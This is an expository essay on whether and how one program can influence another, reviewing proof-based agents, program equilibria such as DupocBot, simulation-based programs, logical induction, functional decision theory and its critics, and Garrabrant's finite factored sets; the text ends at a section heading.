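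An agent can also use the diagonal step on itself by taking any action that it proves it won't take. Nesov worked out how long the proofs are that an agent without a halting oracle must check when it applies this rule in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the correct payoffs have proofs of length at most *L*. If a wrong payoff for some action also had a proof of length at most *L*, combining it with the proof of the correct payoff would give a proof, only slightly longer than 2*L*, that the agent won't take that action. So the agent applies the rule to all proofs up to that length, and if its formal system is sound, no wrong payoff has a proof of length *L* or less.

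This partly answers Slepnev's complaint that the limit is a magic constant, because *L* comes from the problem. A commenter noted that the limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen the proofs about the agent and raise *L* too. Nesov agreed that this could happen.

### When the agent can simulate its predictor

In the Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is weak enough that the agent can simulate it completely before choosing. An agent that runs the simulation knows what is in the opaque box and takes both boxes. If the predictor can work out that the agent will do this, it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

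Nesov's proposed solution changes both programs. The predictor looks for a short proof that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box only if it finds such a proof. The agent spends the first *M* steps of its reasoning looking for a proof that the predictor will fill the box, and takes both boxes if it finds one.

If both programs prove only true statements, the agent can't prove in its first *M* steps that the predictor will fill the opaque box. Such a proof would mean that the predictor had proved that the agent takes one box, yet the agent would then take both. In that time, the agent may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor fills the opaque box. It can act on this immediately, without simulating the predictor to the end. Because the agent decides so early, even a weak predictor may be able to prove what it decides.

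Wei Dai objected that if the predictor fills the box, the record of its run proves this, and a powerful agent would find the proof. Nesov replied that *M* is very small compared with what the agent could do, so the agent decides before it gets to proofs of that length. He had not shown that the agent would take one box and the predictor would fill it, and he listed this as an open problem.

Dai also asked how the agent is supposed to know which parts of the world are opponents whose behaviour it should avoid predicting. Nesov answered that perhaps it should avoid predicting all sorts of facts. If a fact is unpredictable on its own but predictable given the agent's decision, this seemed to him "a good candidate for what gaining control over that event means".

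Roughly, an agent controls an event if, within *M* steps, it can't prove whether the event happens but can prove whether it would happen given each of the agent's possible actions. This definition works for `world2()`. It also explains why the agent in the ASP problem should stop thinking early, since under this definition an agent that finds out what the predictor does no longer controls it.

But the definition also covers cases that don't look like control. Suppose an agent's code returns 1 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd and 2 if it is even, and calculating the digit takes far more than *M* steps. The agent can't prove in time whether the digit is odd, but it can easily prove that the digit is odd if it returns 1 and even if it returns 2. Under the definition, the agent therefore controls the digit. Surely the control runs the other way, since the agent's code uses the digit and nothing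 about the digit depends on the agent. The definition again fails to account for the direction of dependence.

### Programs that receive each other's code

Game theorists have studied mutual analysis in games where each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player could do better by changing only their own program. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

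Tennenholtz's best-known example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who replaces one of them with a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz showed that programs that compare code in this way can produce any achievable payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to.

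CliqueBot relies only on the fact that identical programs behave identically. It treats every other program as an unknown, so it defects even against a copy of itself with one variable renamed. To do better, a program has to derive something about the other program's behaviour from that program's code.

Bárász, Christiano and others described such a program in 2014, and Critch, Dennis and Russell later called a version of it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, of length at most *k*, that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

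It is not obvious what DupocBot does against itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and the other cooperates only if it can prove the same about the first. One might expect both searches to fail. Let S be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot, and leave aside the limit on length for now:

1. Suppose that PA proves S. The search then finds the proof, so DupocBot cooperates and S is true.
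2. This reasoning uses only DupocBot's code, so PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves "if PA proves S, then S".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The self-fulfilling proof that makes cooperation possible here has the same form as the one that led the agent to take five dollars instead of ten.

The two programs don't have to share any code. If they are different versions of DupocBot, let S be the statement that both cooperate. A proof of S yields a proof that each program cooperates, so both searches succeed and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

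A program that has to finish needs the limit *k*, and in 2019 Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that includes one. The theorem applies to statements S(*k*) that mention a limit. Suppose the formal system proves, for all large enough *k*, that if S(*k*) has a proof of length at most *k*, then S(*k*) is true. Then for all large enough *k*, S(*k*) does have a proof of length at most *k*. Roughly, this works because the proof only needs to write *k* in digits, so its length grows much more slowly than *k*. Critch assumed that the system can verify its own proofs in a number of symbols proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem that gives a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that this bound is enough.

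DupocBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because a sound proof system can't prove a false statement. A player facing DupocBot therefore can't get a payoff of 5, and two DupocBots with a large enough *k* form a program equilibrium.

### What a failed search costs

A proof that a search succeeds can be short, because it only has to exhibit what the search finds, but a proof that a search fails may be much longer. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, of length at most *k*, that it defects against itself. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would have proved something false. So it defects, but there is no proof of length at most *k* that it does.

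Nobody knows what DupocBot does against some simple opponents. One of them searches for a proof that its opponent is a particular program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot is not that program, so the search fails and the opponent cooperates. But DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove, within the limit *k*, that the opponent's search, which has the same limit, fails. Whether such a proof exists depends on the open problem of how long a proof a formal system needs to show that it has no short contradictions.

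DupocBot's code still determines the answer. Whether the opponent's cooperation affects DupocBot depends on the length of a proof that neither player chose.

Other cases have surprisingly easy answers. CupodBot is DupocBot with the moves exchanged, so it cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. How the two play against each other was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues noticed a symmetry. The formal system treats the symbols for the two moves alike, so exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The exchange also turns each bot into the other, so CupodBot must do the opposite of whatever DupocBot does in their match. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

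This holds for every *k*, including limits so large that no computer could complete the search. The analysis doesn't follow any steps of either program.

Duclaux and colleagues checked these results in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The outcome is settled for 69 of the 78 pairings of twelve programs, and the other nine depend on open questions about failed searches.

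### Simulating with a chance of stopping

Proofs are of little use when nobody understands how the opponent works. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas anyone can run one. A program can simulate its opponent by running it, but if each program simulates the other, neither simulation ends.

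Oesterheld had proposed a solution in 2019, a program that cooperates at once with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If both players submit this program, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on, but the chain stops at each level with probability ε. It has exactly *n* simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿε and (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 for ε = 0.05.

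The innermost program stops without running a simulation and cooperates. Each program above it copies the move of the program it simulated, so the outermost program cooperates too. Both players therefore always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only when it stops immediately. The defector gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

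| | What it does with the opponent's code | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against a program that always defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CliqueBot | compares it with its own | defects | defects |
| DupocBot | looks for a proof about its move | cooperates if *k* is large enough | defects |
| Oesterheld's program | runs it, most of the time | cooperates | defects, except with probability ε |

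With three players, the number of simulations can grow without limit. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, every simulation leads to 1.9 more on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, but removes at least one number from the front of the sequence it passes on. Each simulated program therefore gets a lower count, which limits the depth of the simulations. The same simulations recur many times, and storing their results reduces the expected running time from infinite to polynomial in 1/ε.

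With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that are strictly better for each player than what the others could hold that player down to. Without them, simulation-based programs can't reach some of Tennenholtz's equilibria. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects can get 14, unless the other two both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate defects with probability 3/4. The others simulate him correctly but separately, so they can't coordinate their responses. Each sees him defect with probability 3/4, so they both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and he averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, he still averages more than 10.

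In the version with shared numbers, programs may also have private random numbers, and Cooper and colleagues need to discourage their use. They note that by Rice's theorem one can't compute whether a program's output depends on its private numbers, so they check instead whether the program accesses them at all. Like taint analysis, this replaces a question about dependence with one about what the program reads.

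### Language models as readers and authors

Proof search and simulation both need either a tractable opponent or a lot of computing time. Language models can analyze a program more roughly, by predicting its behavior from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well this works on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and the researchers ran the strategies to check the predictions.

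The best model tested, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a random string, so it can't have relied mainly on informative names. Mistral Small, a much smaller model, was right 40.2% of the time when it answered directly, worse than a coin toss, and 79.7% when it reasoned step by step first. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But this kind of analysis is not sound, since the answers are sometimes wrong and come with no guarantee. If a model like this were the predictor, the agent's influence on it would be real but unreliable.

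Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 play games by writing programs. Each player submitted one program per round for ten rounds and could read the opponent's previous program before writing the next one. The programs also received the opponent's code when they ran. According to the taint analysis, they used this code most in the first round and much less afterwards. But another model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the programs from later rounds as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

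The language model seems to have done the reading between rounds and written its conclusions into the next program. That program might contain only a fixed response, and anyone who examined it alone would classify it with Parrot. The influence came through the program's author, the language model, so whether it counts as influence between the two programs depends on whether we take a program's history into account.

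Real players may know something about each other without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. A cautious program might cooperate only if there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. One simulation used eight kinds of program with this level of caution, and their information came from comparing how the programs behave. When this information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, all equilibria were mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. These figures assume that DupocBot finds no proof in cases where it is an open question whether one exists.

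They also proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent learns, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, in which neither player sees any code. In that case, one program's behaviour can't affect the other's, however sophisticated the programs are.

### With the input and without it

These games show that two programs can depend on each other through proofs, without sharing code and without either having to run first. An equality between outputs gives no direction of dependence, but that isn't a defect for two DupocBots, because each depends on the other.

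Each program takes the other's code as an input, so its dependence on the other is ordinary dependence on an input. DupocBot defects when given a program that always defects and, if *k* is large enough, cooperates when given one that cooperates with everyone. The programs are "constructed in particular ways" to have this dependence, which is the case that Nesov set aside.

We can get closer to his question by writing the opponent's description into the program, which removes the input. `DupocBot ⌈DupocBot⌉` is a constant program. Someone who receives it without labels would first have to find out which part is a description and what it describes. That may not be difficult in this case.

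Suppose we run the program through an optimising compiler, which looks for simpler code with the same output. If the compiler can find the proof by Löb's theorem, it can replace the whole program with a single instruction to cooperate. The new program gives the same output, but it contains no description of the opponent and analyses nothing. Its relation to its opponent is the same as Parrot's relation to Counter.

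So if "behaviour" means only output, analysis can't be a relation between the behaviours of two programs, because one of these two programs analyses its opponent and the other doesn't. Nesov allowed "behaviour" to mean whatever a sensible account needs. An account based on analysis would need "behaviour" to include how the second program arrives at its output, and the account would have to say which differences in that process matter.

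## Can probability, shared information or causal graphs define the influence?

Someone who hasn't run two programs can still judge how likely their outputs are to agree. An account of influence based on probability starts from such judgments, so it doesn't require one program to contain the other.

Let P and Q be constant programs that each print 0 or 1. A reasoner has read both and partly understands them, but has had no time to run them. These are its credences, or degrees of belief, in the four combinations of outputs:

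| | Q prints 1 | Q prints 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P prints 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| P prints 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The probability that Q prints 1, given that P prints 1, is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Given that P prints 0, it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1. Because these probabilities differ, we might say that P influences Q for this reasoner, and measure the strength of the influence by the difference, 0.8. Parrot always prints 9, so learning Counter's output wouldn't change anyone's expectations about Parrot.

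These figures are informative about both of P's possible outputs, whereas provable implications become vacuous for every output that P doesn't give. The figures also come in degrees, which an account needs to cover predictors who are only fairly good.

But the relation holds in both directions. The probability that P prints 1 is 0.9 if Q prints 1 and 0.1 if Q prints 0. The two pairs of figures match because this table is symmetric. In any table, though, if learning P's output would change the reasoner's expectations about Q, learning Q's output would change its expectations about P. We therefore can't use conditional probability to determine which program is the predictor.

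### Betting on theorems

Ordinary probability theory doesn't permit the credences in this table, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and any true statement about what a constant program prints is a logical truth. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a theory of credences for reasoners who haven't yet worked everything out.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in statements such as "P prints 1". A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. Every day a theorem prover settles a few more statements, and traders, which are programs with a limited running time, buy and sell shares. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They proved that a computable procedure can set prices that meet this condition.

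This condition implies that the prices approach a coherent probability distribution in the long run. If no quick method predicts the very distant digits of π, statements that one of those digits is odd come to be priced at about 0.5 long before the prover settles them. If the market faces an endless series of program pairs, each with provably equal outputs, the prices for the two outputs in a pair come together well before anyone computes either output. So a reasoner can learn that programs agree without knowing what they print. But these are long-run guarantees, and none of them ensures that the market has sensible prices for a particular pair on a particular day.

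Logical induction also doesn't determine what to believe about outputs that a program won't give. Suppose the reasoner runs P and sees it print 1. The bottom row of the table falls to zero, the top row becomes 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability that Q prints 1 given that P prints 0 is now 0/0, which is undefined. The figure of 0.1 from before the run isn't reliable either. A bet on Q's output that counts only if P prints 0 is called off when P prints 1, so a trader can bet foolishly on that case without losing money. In the discussion of William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Abram Demski agreed that logical induction had so far produced only conditional credences of this evidential kind.

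The reasoner could keep a little doubt about P. If it thinks there is one chance in a million that it misread the output, and misreading has nothing to do with Q, then the figure of 0.1 still holds. This helps less when the reasoner is itself the program in question. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the better action, it should expect to have been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the better action looks worse. The conditional credence is well defined, but it describes the action's causes rather than its effects.

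### Two programs for one digit of π

A program called Series calculates π from a formula that John Machin found in 1706, which adds up many small fractions. Another program, called Means, calculates π by repeatedly averaging pairs of numbers. Each prints 1 if the trillionth decimal digit is odd and 0 if it is even. Someone who knows that both methods are correct, but doesn't know the digit, has these credences:

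| | Means prints 1 | Means prints 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Series prints 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Series prints 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The conditional probabilities are now 1 and 0, so by this measure the influence is as strong as it can be. Yet the programs agree because they calculate the same digit, and neither analyses the other or seems to influence it.

Perfect correlation can also come from how a case reaches our attention. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that trades shares and fears a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher already knows whether the scandal is real, and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains this rule. Given that the agent has received the message, it pays exactly when there is no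 scandal. An agent that acts on conditional credences therefore pays, although paying has no effect on the scandal. The correlation exists because the researcher sends no message in the other two combinations of scandal and response.

The π programs raise a harder question, because `agent()` and `agent2()` also agree perfectly. Someone who knows this, but doesn't know how many boxes they take, could have exactly the credences in the table above. So nothing calculated from those credences can explain why `agent()` influences its predictor while Series doesn't influence Means.

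Nesov requires only that the two outputs be equal and that we know they are. They could be equal because a predictor studies the agent. But somebody could also have written `agent2()` without knowing about `agent()`, as a program that reasons about the boxes in its own way and reaches the same answer. The two programs would then be related just as Series and Means are.

Another explanation is that `agent()` chooses. It returns 1 because it has worked out that returning 1 goes with a full box, and its agreement with `agent2()` is part of its reason. Series doesn't consider what follows from the digit it prints. This difference is why it makes sense to advise `agent()` but not Series. However, the difference is in how `agent()` arrives at its own output, and it doesn't establish that `agent2()` depends on `agent()`. If somebody wrote `agent2()` independently, it seems more natural to say that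 both programs answer the same question about what to do, as Series and Means answer the same question about π.

### Measuring what two objects share

Credences belong to a reasoner. Algorithmic information theory offers a measure of what two objects have in common that needs no reasoner, and it applies to single objects that could not have been otherwise. Fix a universal machine, and let K(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes it print *x*. Let K(*x*,*y*) be the length of the shortest program that prints both *x* and *y*. Their algorithmic mutual information is

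I(*x*:*y*) = K(*x*) + K(*y*) − K(*x*,*y*)

The algorithmic mutual information I(*x*:*y*) is the number of bits you save by describing *x* and *y* together instead of separately. If *x* and *y* are copies of the same random string of a million bits, each has a Kolmogorov complexity K of about a million, and so does the pair, because a program can print the string twice. So I(*x*:*y*) is about a million. For two unrelated random strings, it is about zero.

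Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf based a theory of causation on this measure in 2010. They use a graph with an arrow from each object to every object that it directly helped to produce. Under their algorithmic Markov condition, given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the object shares at most a small constant amount of further information with all the objects in the graph that it did not help to produce, directly or indirectly. It follows that if two objects share a lot of information, either one helped to produce the other or something else helped to produce both.

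The measure gives a sensible result for long stretches of π. A short program can print the first million digits, so their K is small, and two programs that both print them share only a little information. If two people publish the same million random digits, the two publications share far more information, and we would rightly suspect copying.

But a decision in Newcomb's problem takes only one bit to record. K(*x*) depends on the choice of universal machine, and changing the machine can change it by a constant of hundreds of bits. This hardly matters for long strings, but for a one-bit output the constant is larger than anything we could want to measure. The formula also depends only on the two outputs, so I(*x*:*y*) is the same for Counter and Reader as for Counter and Parrot, because all three programs print 9.

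Applying the measure to the programs' code gives larger numbers, but they don't measure influence. Suppose two unrelated programs each contain the same million-bit library and a thousand bits of their own, none of which can be compressed. Then K is 1,001,000 for each program and 1,002,000 for the pair, so they share a million bits of information. Their behaviour can still be unrelated. A program that checks whether the agent's source code, read as a number, is prime shares all of the agent's code without depending on what the agent does. A predictor that relies on a general theorem about agents may share almost none of the agent's code, even though it predicts what the agent does.

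If we know about the library, we can take it as given. Describing each program then takes a thousand bits and describing the pair takes two thousand, so the shared information disappears. The algorithmic Markov condition requires this, since the library is a common cause of the two texts. But Janzing and Schölkopf's theory concerns how objects came to resemble each other, and a lambda term has no history. Their measure also ignores running time. Given a program's code, describing its output takes almost no further bits, because one can run the code. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish what a reasoner has computed from what it hasn't, the distinction that made the credences about P and Q informative.

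### One node for two programs

If the agent and its predictor answer the same question, we can put the answer into a causal graph as a separate node, as *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) does.

In Judea Pearl's causal graphs, each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. An intervention sets one node directly and changes only the nodes downstream of it. Causal decision theory intervenes on the node for the agent's physical act. Soares and Fallenstein apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The two acts have separate nodes with no path from one to the other, so the agent compares its options as if the identical programs could act differently. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth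 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects.

Functional decision theory adds a node for the output of the mathematical function that the agent uses to decide. Arrows run from this node to the act and to the prediction. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, setting the node to "one box" makes the opaque box full with probability 0.99, for an average of $990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" makes the box full with probability 0.01, for an average of $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

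Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. Two working calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and no signal has to pass between them. What a scribe copies from a calculator's display also subjunctively depends on the calculator, so ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if two calculators both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented the theory, including subjunctive dependence, in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

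In the graph, the function influences both the agent and the predictor, and neither of them influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares note that they use a shared function only to simplify the exposition, and could instead say that the two decision-makers depend on each other. Under either description, the dependence between the two programs has no direction, but Nesov's question presupposes one.

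The theory also doesn't specify how to find the arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that takes any mathematical statement and updates a reasoner's credences to what they would be if that statement were true. With it, one could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They found it unclear how to define such an operation, so their theory takes the graph as given. They say that working out these dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

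Another proposal is to ask what would happen if the agent used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But the predictor predicts the agent's real function. To make the prediction match the act, you have to imagine that everyone who predicts the real function predicts the substitute's behavior instead. You then need to know who those predictors are and how they would change, which was the original problem.

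Demski defended the theory by replying that causal decision theory also takes its graph as given. He suggested that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers. This comparison is fair for robots that can gather data, but Pearl has worked out how to infer causal arrows from data, and no comparable method exists for dependence between computations.

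### Following the errors

Pearl's approach does suggest a way to find the arrow between Counter and Reader. Suppose a reasoner hasn't checked either program carefully and thinks each might contain a mistake, but knows that Reader contains an exact description of Counter, including any mistakes. If Counter has a mistake that makes it print 7, Reader will prove that Counter prints 7 and print 7 too. But if the mistake is in Reader's own code, Counter still prints 9. Doubts about Counter therefore affect what the reasoner expects from both programs, while doubts about Reader affect only what it expects from Reader, so the arrow points from Counter to Reader.

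The reasoner can use the same doubts to distinguish influence from a shared source. Suppose it learns for certain that the trillionth digit of π is odd but still thinks that Series and Means each have a 10% chance of containing a mistake. If Series then prints 0, the reasoner still gives Means a 90% chance of printing 1, since the mistakes are independent. By contrast, a program that analysed Series would also print 0.

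This handles direction and shared sources better than credences about the outputs alone, but it works only while the reasoner has doubts. Once the reasoner has checked Counter's code, the probability of a mistake in Counter is zero and the pattern disappears, even though the programs have not changed. The method also requires someone to decide which mistakes are worth considering and to know which piece of Reader describes Counter, as editing Counter's code already did.

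### Supposing that mathematics were different

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who recommended major revisions when he refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that nobody has a good model of what it means to suppose a mathematical falsehood. When mathematicians assume that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows, including a contradiction. If the theory's suppositions work the same way, it is true that an agent whose function recommended two boxes would find the opaque box empty, and equally true that it would find a million dollars there.

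Schwarz also doubts that the revised credences are still probabilities. An agent that supposes its function gives a different output is presumably still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms entail that the function doesn't give that output. The agent is then certain of the axioms and also certain that something they entail is false, which no classical probability function permits.

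He also worries about how much else should change when we imagine a different output. Suppose the function really outputs B for one problem and B′ for another. If we imagine that it outputs A for the first problem, does it still output B′ for the second? If it might not, an agent could choose A because of what it would gain from a different choice in the second problem. Schwarz gives an example of how much a single node can affect. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably followed the same decision theory when he made the same choice. If the theory recommended against having children, you might never have been born, so it recommends having them. Most people would find it odd to say that you are influencing your father's decision.

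Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. Demski added that logical induction shows how credences can keep many of the virtues of probabilities even when one isn't certain of every consequence of what one knows. That answers part of Schwarz's second objection, but only for people who don't yet know the output. The agent in functional decision theory can be almost certain which option it will take while it considers the other one.

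### Which function does a program compute?

MacAskill objects that a predictor can predict you without computing your function, or representing it at all. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two, the predictor might look only at your nationality. No shared node would then connect your decision to the prediction, so functional decision theory would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the intuition in favour of taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

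Several people replied that taking both boxes is right in this case, because choosing one box won't change a prediction based only on nationality. By the same reasoning, your decision doesn't seem to influence the prediction. Demski described an intermediate case in which a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that affects how they choose. If you are one of them and choose differently, the others might too, which would slightly change the statistics the predictor uses.

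MacAskill's deeper objection is that no fact settles which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator works out sums and reverses their signs. If the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculator computes the same function as ours in a different notation. The machine is the same in both cases, so whether a predictor computes your function would depend on how we choose to read its symbols, and so would the decision that the theory recommends.

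This is a form of the triviality problem for implementation. MacAskill adds that if some process in the American economy happens to have the same structure as your decision function, imagining a different output of that function means imagining a different economy as well.

One reply is that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple translation turns either one's outputs into the other's, and that this is enough. If a simulation of you announces its choice in French, you can still work out what it will say when you take one box. The reading that matters for the problem is the one the predictor uses to fill the box. This reply works well when something in the problem, such as the predictor, acts on the output, but it doesn't exclude the accidental match with the economy. Demski accepted that a successful account would have to exclude such matches, but thought that we also need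 facts about which computations are running for other purposes, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering.

Turing machines and lambda terms have symbols fixed in advance, so the foreign calculator is less of a problem for them. But constant programs cause a similar problem. Counter and Parrot have the same output and no inputs, so they compute the same function and would share one node. To avoid this, we have to describe Counter more narrowly. A node for "the last digit of the thousandth prime" has arrows to Counter, to Reader, and to a program that finds the same prime by another method. A node for "what Counter's code prints" seems to have arrows only to Counter and Reader. Both descriptions are true of Counter, so we already need an opinion about what influences what to choose between them.

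The debate has made little progress. In June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* still called the theory too underspecified to give real recommendations. Nine days later, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* said the debate had reached an impasse.

### Variables that are copies of each other

Scott Garrabrant thinks Pearl's graphs are the wrong tool for such cases. In Daniel Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he says that inference with these graphs works badly when one variable is a deterministic function of another, as a perfect prediction is of what it predicts. His more basic objection is that a variable is nothing more than its information content, so if X′ is a copy of X, it makes no sense to ask whether a third variable Y responds to X or to X′.

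His replacement starts with a set of possibilities and a list of independent questions, called factors, whose answers together pick out one possibility. For example, if the possibilities are the 32 strings of five bits, the factors could be "what is the first bit?", "what is the second bit?" and so on. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of the first bit contains one factor, and the history of "do the first two bits match?" contains two. Histories put variables in an order in time without using arrows. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's, so the first bit comes before "do the first two bits match?"

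Two copies have the same history, so neither comes strictly before the other. Garrabrant says that in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a single variable for what you do, at one point in "logical time", affects both the filling of the box and your choice. If you can also simulate the predictor, there seems to be a loop, because your decision depends on a prediction of your decision. Garrabrant suggests that such loops come from confusing a variable with a less detailed version of it. A prediction that you examine while deciding is only part of your computation, so it can't include every step. It is a less detailed description of what you do, and a less detailed description never comes later than a more detailed one.

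On this view, part of Nesov's question goes away, because if two outputs are copies, there is nothing more to find out about which one depends on the other. That is plausible for Series and Means, and for two runs of the same program. It is harder to accept for Counter and Reader, because their complete runs are quite different and Reader's is partly about Counter's. We can treat the runs as separate variables, but each determines the digit 9, so the digit comes before both. Reader's dependence on Counter again becomes a dependence of both on something earlier.

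Constant programs also cause a technical problem. If the set of possibilities includes only what is logically possible, Counter prints 9 in all of them. No factor is needed to determine its output, so its history is empty, and so is Reader's. To get a useful result, we must include possibilities in which Counter prints something else, and then choose the factors. The theory doesn't determine what Reader prints in those possibilities.

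The accounts compare like this on the five tests:

| | Needs no written occurrence | Gives a direction | Doesn't relate every pair | Separates influence from a shared source | Works without labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credences about outputs | yes | no | yes, until the outputs are known | no | yes, given a reasoner |
| Information shared by outputs | yes | no | too coarse to tell for short outputs | no | yes |
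| Information shared by code | often misses the link without one | no | yes, but counts shared libraries | no | yes |
| Functional decision theory | yes | only from the function to each program | depends on the choice of node | no | no, someone must draw the graph |
| Credences about errors | yes | yes | yes, until someone checks the code | yes | no, someone must choose the errors |
| Garrabrant's factors | yes | not between copies | depends on the possibilities | no | no, someone must choose the factors |

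### Doing without the counterfactuals

The question may not have the kind of answer sought in these accounts. In 2020 Jessica Taylor, who had worked on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed two alternatives to logical counterfactuals.

The first is to deny that there are any facts about what would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted differently. The agent can decide without them. While it is still uncertain what it will do, it can reason with statements of the form "if I do this, I get that", which are false only when the first part is true and the second is false. Most of these statements become vacuous after it acts, but it no longer needs them. On this view, `agent()` can use its connection with `agent2()` to decide, but that connection consists only of what `agent()` could work out before deciding. Counter and Reader decide nothing, so there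 would be no facts about influence between them.

The second alternative is to imagine that the agent had different source code, which doesn't require changing any mathematical truth. If a program with this code can't take two boxes, then an agent that took two boxes would have had different code. It would have had different code earlier too, so whoever wrote it would have written something else. A predictor that read the code would then have read the different code and made the other prediction.

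This works well for physical predictors. It also explains what is wrong with editing Counter's code while leaving Reader unchanged. If Counter had always had different code, an accurate description of it would have been different too. But this relies on a history in which someone wrote the code and someone else copied or studied it. Between two lambda terms alone, nothing determines that a change in one would have come with a change in the other. And since infinitely many programs print 7, we still have to specify which of them Counter would have been.

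A related view is that social convention partly determines which counterfactuals are valid. This would explain why each account so far has required someone to choose a limit on proofs, a node, a list of possible mistakes or a "reasonable" change to a program. One objection is that the meaning of every word depends on convention. People agreed on what "prime" means, but that didn't let them decide which numbers are prime. If our conventions about influence likewise settled every case, influence would be as objective as primality, and somebody could write down the definition.

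So far nobody has, and the convention view has trouble explaining the easy cases. People agree that Reader's output follows Counter's and that Parrot's doesn't, although hardly anyone has been taught a rule about constant programs. They may be extending habits formed with machines and other people, where you can change one thing and watch whether another changes with it. If so, people should agree about programs that resemble a machine and its observer, and disagree where they have no such experience to draw on, as they do over whether a mathematician's breakfast controls a program that logs every computation.

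## What does this mean for theories of agents that are part of their world?

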